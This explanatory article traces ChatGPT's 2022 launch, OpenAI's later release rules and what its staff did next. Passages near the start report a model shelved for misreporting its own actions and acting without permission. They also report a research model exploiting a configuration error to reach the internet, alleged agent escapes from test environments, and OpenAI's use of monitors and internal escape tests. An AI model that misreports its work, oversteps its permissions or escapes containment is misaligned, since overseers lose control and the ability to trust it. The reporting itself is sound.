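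Leike was very optimistic that this would make jailbreaking much harder, but unsure that the problem would ever go away entirely. His doubt was justified, since in late 2026 OpenAI still had outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, which would be unnecessary if training had solved the problem. A successful jailbreak could also do much more damage than in 2022. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had significantly strengthened the model's protections as a result.

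Political bias is the only fault for which any of the four admits to a specific misjudgment. Schulman says the team underestimated the public's interest in ChatGPT's politics and could have lessened the problem by making better decisions when collecting training data. He doesn't say which decisions. One may have been to let a single rater's opinion settle most comparisons, as with InstructGPT, including those on divisive questions.

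Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 was also unlikely to reveal political bias. If the older model leaned the same way, ChatGPT would have looked no worse. Developers building products also had less reason than the public to ask a model for its opinions.

### The release bar in 2026

OpenAI's later rules are based on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Agarwal's comparison with GPT-3.5 would not satisfy such a rule, because an earlier model's availability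 doesn't reduce what the new one can do.

OpenAI's safety practices did not become stricter at every step. When the framework came out, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Safety evaluations were still voluntary in the United States and Britain. By May 2026, California and the European Union had new requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices matched them.

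The clearest contrast with 2022 came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) gives the reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

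Schulman's 2022 rule would also have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. He said ChatGPT was ready to release as long as it was better than existing models on factuality and other safety issues, and Astra was worse than its predecessor on two such issues. OpenAI still compared new models with earlier ones, but it now had tests that could detect a decline in a model's honesty about its own actions, and it was willing to give up a planned release because of the results.

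OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. The 2022 argument would make a poor safety case, mainly because it contained no estimate of how many people would use ChatGPT or what they would use it for.

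OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape the barriers, much as it once had chatbots attack ChatGPT. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Four years after employees tried to break ChatGPT to make it safe for the public, OpenAI also had to establish that a model was safe for its employees to use.

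OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence in them, though it doesn't claim that its barriers can't be breached. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On the day OpenAI described its new safeguards, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped testing environments.

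## Why was OpenAI surprised, and what does the article leave out about the launch?

ChatGPT's success surprised some of the four speakers more than others. Fedus had thought it was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed, but he says the private beta gave the team confidence that people might really enjoy it. Schulman expected it to gain a following, but not to become nearly as popular with the general public as it did. Agarwal says that people who constantly work on language models forget how surprising the models can be to everyone else. Leike says that the team doesn't know what made ChatGPT go viral, and that he would love to know.

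Agarwal's remark is close to the explanation her colleagues gave later, but the article doesn't mention that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before the launch, as Schulman told Patel. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman said nobody at OpenAI was that excited about ChatGPT because they already had a much stronger model. Brockman agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), saying that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one. He said he had been sure that GPT-4 would change the world but had failed to foresee that people would love GPT-3.5.

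### Why ChatGPT caught on

Leike points out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, so the underlying model alone can't explain ChatGPT's sudden popularity. In November 2022 OpenAI added a chat window, training on dialogue, and free public access.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, emphasised how people accessed the model. In a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, she said the API and ChatGPT were fundamentally the same technology, with perhaps a small difference in the human feedback training. But ChatGPT captured people's imagination and got them to use it every day, which the API had not done.

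Schulman told Patel that the chat format also made training easier. Completing a text helpfully is a vague task, which caused problems for both the earlier models and the people labelling their data. But people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so the chat models had a more coherent personality and were more accurate about their own limitations.

He didn't think this training accounted for everything. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning, apparently text-davinci-003. Schulman thought adding a chat interface to that model would have got "decently close" to ChatGPT, although the model was worse at getting facts right and recognizing its limits. This weakens Leike's comparison somewhat. Developers had had the base model for most of a year, but they had only just received the version most like ChatGPT, so that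 version's lack of fame in November 2022 proves little.

A chat window didn't guarantee success either. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months earlier, and Roose reports that it flopped. According to The Verge, OpenAI had shown its own chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference that year and drawn almost no interest. ChatGPT's beta test is even harder to explain, because the friends and family who took part had both a chat window and a model trained on dialogue, yet most of them didn't use it every day. Brockman told Fortune that the testers weren't sure what they were supposed to talk about.

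The testers had no crowd of other users to copy. Schulman suggested to Manke that people show one another how to use ChatGPT and get ideas from what others do with it. He also remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the release. Each screenshot showed an example of what to type, and anyone who saw one could try it at once because ChatGPT was free. This seems the best explanation of why ChatGPT spread so fast, and why a test on a few dozen people gave so little warning. But sharing examples wouldn't have made a bad chatbot popular. Schulman thought ChatGPT might also have been slightly above some threshold of reliability that earlier models hadn't reached.

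### Forecasts and user numbers

Most guesses in the internal poll were 50,000 users or fewer. Someone suggested a million, which others called wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000. The poll and the pool may have been separate, or someone may have suggested a million without betting on it. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, ten times the highest bet. Fortune reported that Altman also would have expected less. He told an audience in January 2023 that he would have guessed "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything".

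People at OpenAI also expected the growth to stop. In an OpenAI podcast episode (2025), Turley recalled wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken. On the third day he thought the craze would die off, and by the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. The podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, remembered Altman saying at the company Christmas party that interest would die down.

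Some of OpenAI's modesty about ChatGPT was deliberate. Roose reports that Altman discouraged employees from boasting about it, and in December asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying it had reached two million users. People familiar with Altman's views said he worried that hype could provoke regulators or raise expectations for later releases. Fedus may well be sincere when he tells Heaven that the team "didn't want to oversell" ChatGPT, but this is also what Altman wanted employees to say.

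Two figures for ChatGPT's users two months after launch are widely quoted. Two people who knew OpenAI's own numbers told Roose that it had more than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that over 100 million people had visited the site. Such an estimate can include people who visited without signing up, and can count one person's phone and laptop separately.

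As a rough check, Roose's figure of five million visits a day comes to 150 million a month, or five for each of 30 million users but only one and a half for each of 100 million. Thirty million is probably closer to the number of people actually using the chatbot, and it fits Heaven's phrase "tens of millions".

By November 2025 about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. In September 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that it had a billion users, and he thought that about a third of the US population used it weekly.

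### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI nearly gave up on ChatGPT, though readers of Heaven's article could easily assume that the team built it, tested it and released it when it was ready.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a model searched the internet to answer questions. Schulman told Patel that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version had to be conversational. His team worked on it for most of 2022, but after GPT-4 finished training, "people forgot about chat for a little while".

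*The A.I. Era Begins Right Now* (Konrad and Cai, 2023), a Forbes article that Willison quotes, reports that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to focus on versions for particular fields. The specialised versions failed to catch on inside the company, and Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI also lacked the right data to train them. Fortune described his account of releasing the general chatbot after all as almost a Hail Mary.

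In mid-November an executive told employees that they would be releasing a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. The news confused some of them, Roose writes, because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. To meet the date, the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and resisted adding features. It left out a history of past conversations, which was the first thing users asked for.

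Murati recalled worrying the week before the launch that ChatGPT wasn't good enough. The night before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, who later became chief research officer, said on OpenAI's podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and that the team still had to decide whether to go ahead.

People involved have given several reasons for the release:

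| Account | Reason for launching in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Roose's unnamed sources, February 2023 | Rivals might release chatbots first, and feedback would improve GPT-4 |
| Konrad and Cai, February 2023 | The specialised chatbots had failed, and tools like Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had set off a boom in AI |
| Murati, speaking to a16z | Researchers' feedback would help make GPT-4 safer and more reliable |
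| Fedus and Kim, speaking to The Verge, December 2024 | Schulman and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly |
| Brockman, speaking to Stratechery, September 2026 | OpenAI wanted tested infrastructure in place before GPT-4 |

These reasons are mostly compatible, but fear of a rival explains the two-week deadline better than the others do. OpenAI could have gathered feedback or tested its servers in January and still been ahead of GPT-4. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), the feared rival was Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, and the rumour that it was about to release a chatbot was wrong. Turley gave a more ordinary explanation, that the approaching holidays were a natural deadline. Mayne added that work which missed a certain point in November tended to slip to February. Both explanations could be true, since executives worried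 about a competitor would have been especially unwilling to lose two months.

Fortune also suggested that OpenAI may have timed the release to help it raise money. OpenAI was in the middle of a large funding round but said the timing was a coincidence.

Brockman's account of the launch as a rehearsal for GPT-4 fits what happened afterward. The login system became a major bottleneck, and engineers had to move more efficient code from research into the public service. Turley remembered running out of graphics processors and database connections. OpenAI would have wanted to find these problems before releasing GPT-4. But an audience of 50,000 would have been a small rehearsal for a model that Brockman expected to change the world. The earlier accounts also don't mention infrastructure as a motive. Brockman introduced the rehearsal explanation as "the way I thought about it", so it may have been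 his own reason for supporting the launch rather than the company's reason for ordering it.

### Where the witnesses disagree

Roose's sources attribute the decision to OpenAI's top executives. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote and Altman also pushed for an early release. Both accounts could describe the same decision. Schulman led the work on ChatGPT, so his team would have seen him win the argument, while employees working on GPT-4 would only have heard an executive announce the result.

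The accounts of Altman's role are harder to reconcile. According to Forbes, he helped shelve the chatbot in the autumn, but according to The Verge, he argued for its release in November. He probably changed his mind, since Roose writes that the top executives did.

Accounts of the number of testers also vary. Schulman remembered "maybe 30 or 40 friends and family", and The Verge reported about 50, which could be the same group. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use ChatGPT, which he took as a sign that it lacked appeal. He may have been thinking of the contractors who tried early versions and rated the answers. If so, the payments are weak evidence of whether people liked ChatGPT, because rating answers was a job.

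Accounts of how much the testers liked ChatGPT vary by speaker and date. Schulman told Heaven that they had positive impressions, and told Manke that they basically liked it but "no one really raved about it". Brockman remembered a cooler response, but Kim recalled two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. These accounts could all be true, since only about five people, a tenth of the testers, used it daily. According to The Verge, the team only later came to see those few enthusiasts as a promising sign. Fedus described his confidence to Heaven after ChatGPT had succeeded, so he may have remembered the beta as more encouraging than it had seemed in November.

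Turley's memory of the schedule is less reliable. He said on the OpenAI podcast that he thought the project had not yet started weeks before the launch, although Schulman's team had been working on the chatbot for most of the year. He was probably thinking of the work to turn it into a public product, and he called the period "a blur".

### What the board knew

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2022, said in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned about it on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time she spoke, said OpenAI was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues. He cited an outside review that found the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 was not about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor's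 response did not address her claim about the launch, though Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

Toner's claim is plausible, because executives who expected a few tens of thousands of users might not have thought the release important enough to tell the board about. But the outside directors would then have had no chance to question that forecast.

### What the speakers did later

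Agarwal was still at OpenAI in March 2025, when she co-wrote a study of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional well-being. Fedus became head of post-training, which fine-tunes models after their main training. He told The Verge in December 2024 that the ChatGPT of two years earlier "couldn't even do arithmetic", and that the goal was now to build something people could talk to, call, and trust to work for them. He left in March 2025 and cofounded Periodic Labs, a startup that uses AI for scientific research.

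Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, a company Murati had founded. While still at OpenAI, he gave Patel a more cautious version of the case for releasing imperfect systems. He hoped developers would keep releasing models, each slightly better than the last, as long as safety improved along with ability, and would slow down if things began to look frightening. If far more capable AI arrived much sooner than expected, he thought companies might need to agree on limits to training and release.

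Leike resigned in May 2024 and also joined Anthropic. He said that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising the company's general priorities and did not say that releasing ChatGPT had been a mistake. But in March 2023 he had told Heaven that OpenAI put a lot of emphasis on watching how people used ChatGPT and reacting to what it found. That approach works only if a company gives safety enough staff and attention to act on what it learns, and by 2024 Leike no longer believed OpenAI did.
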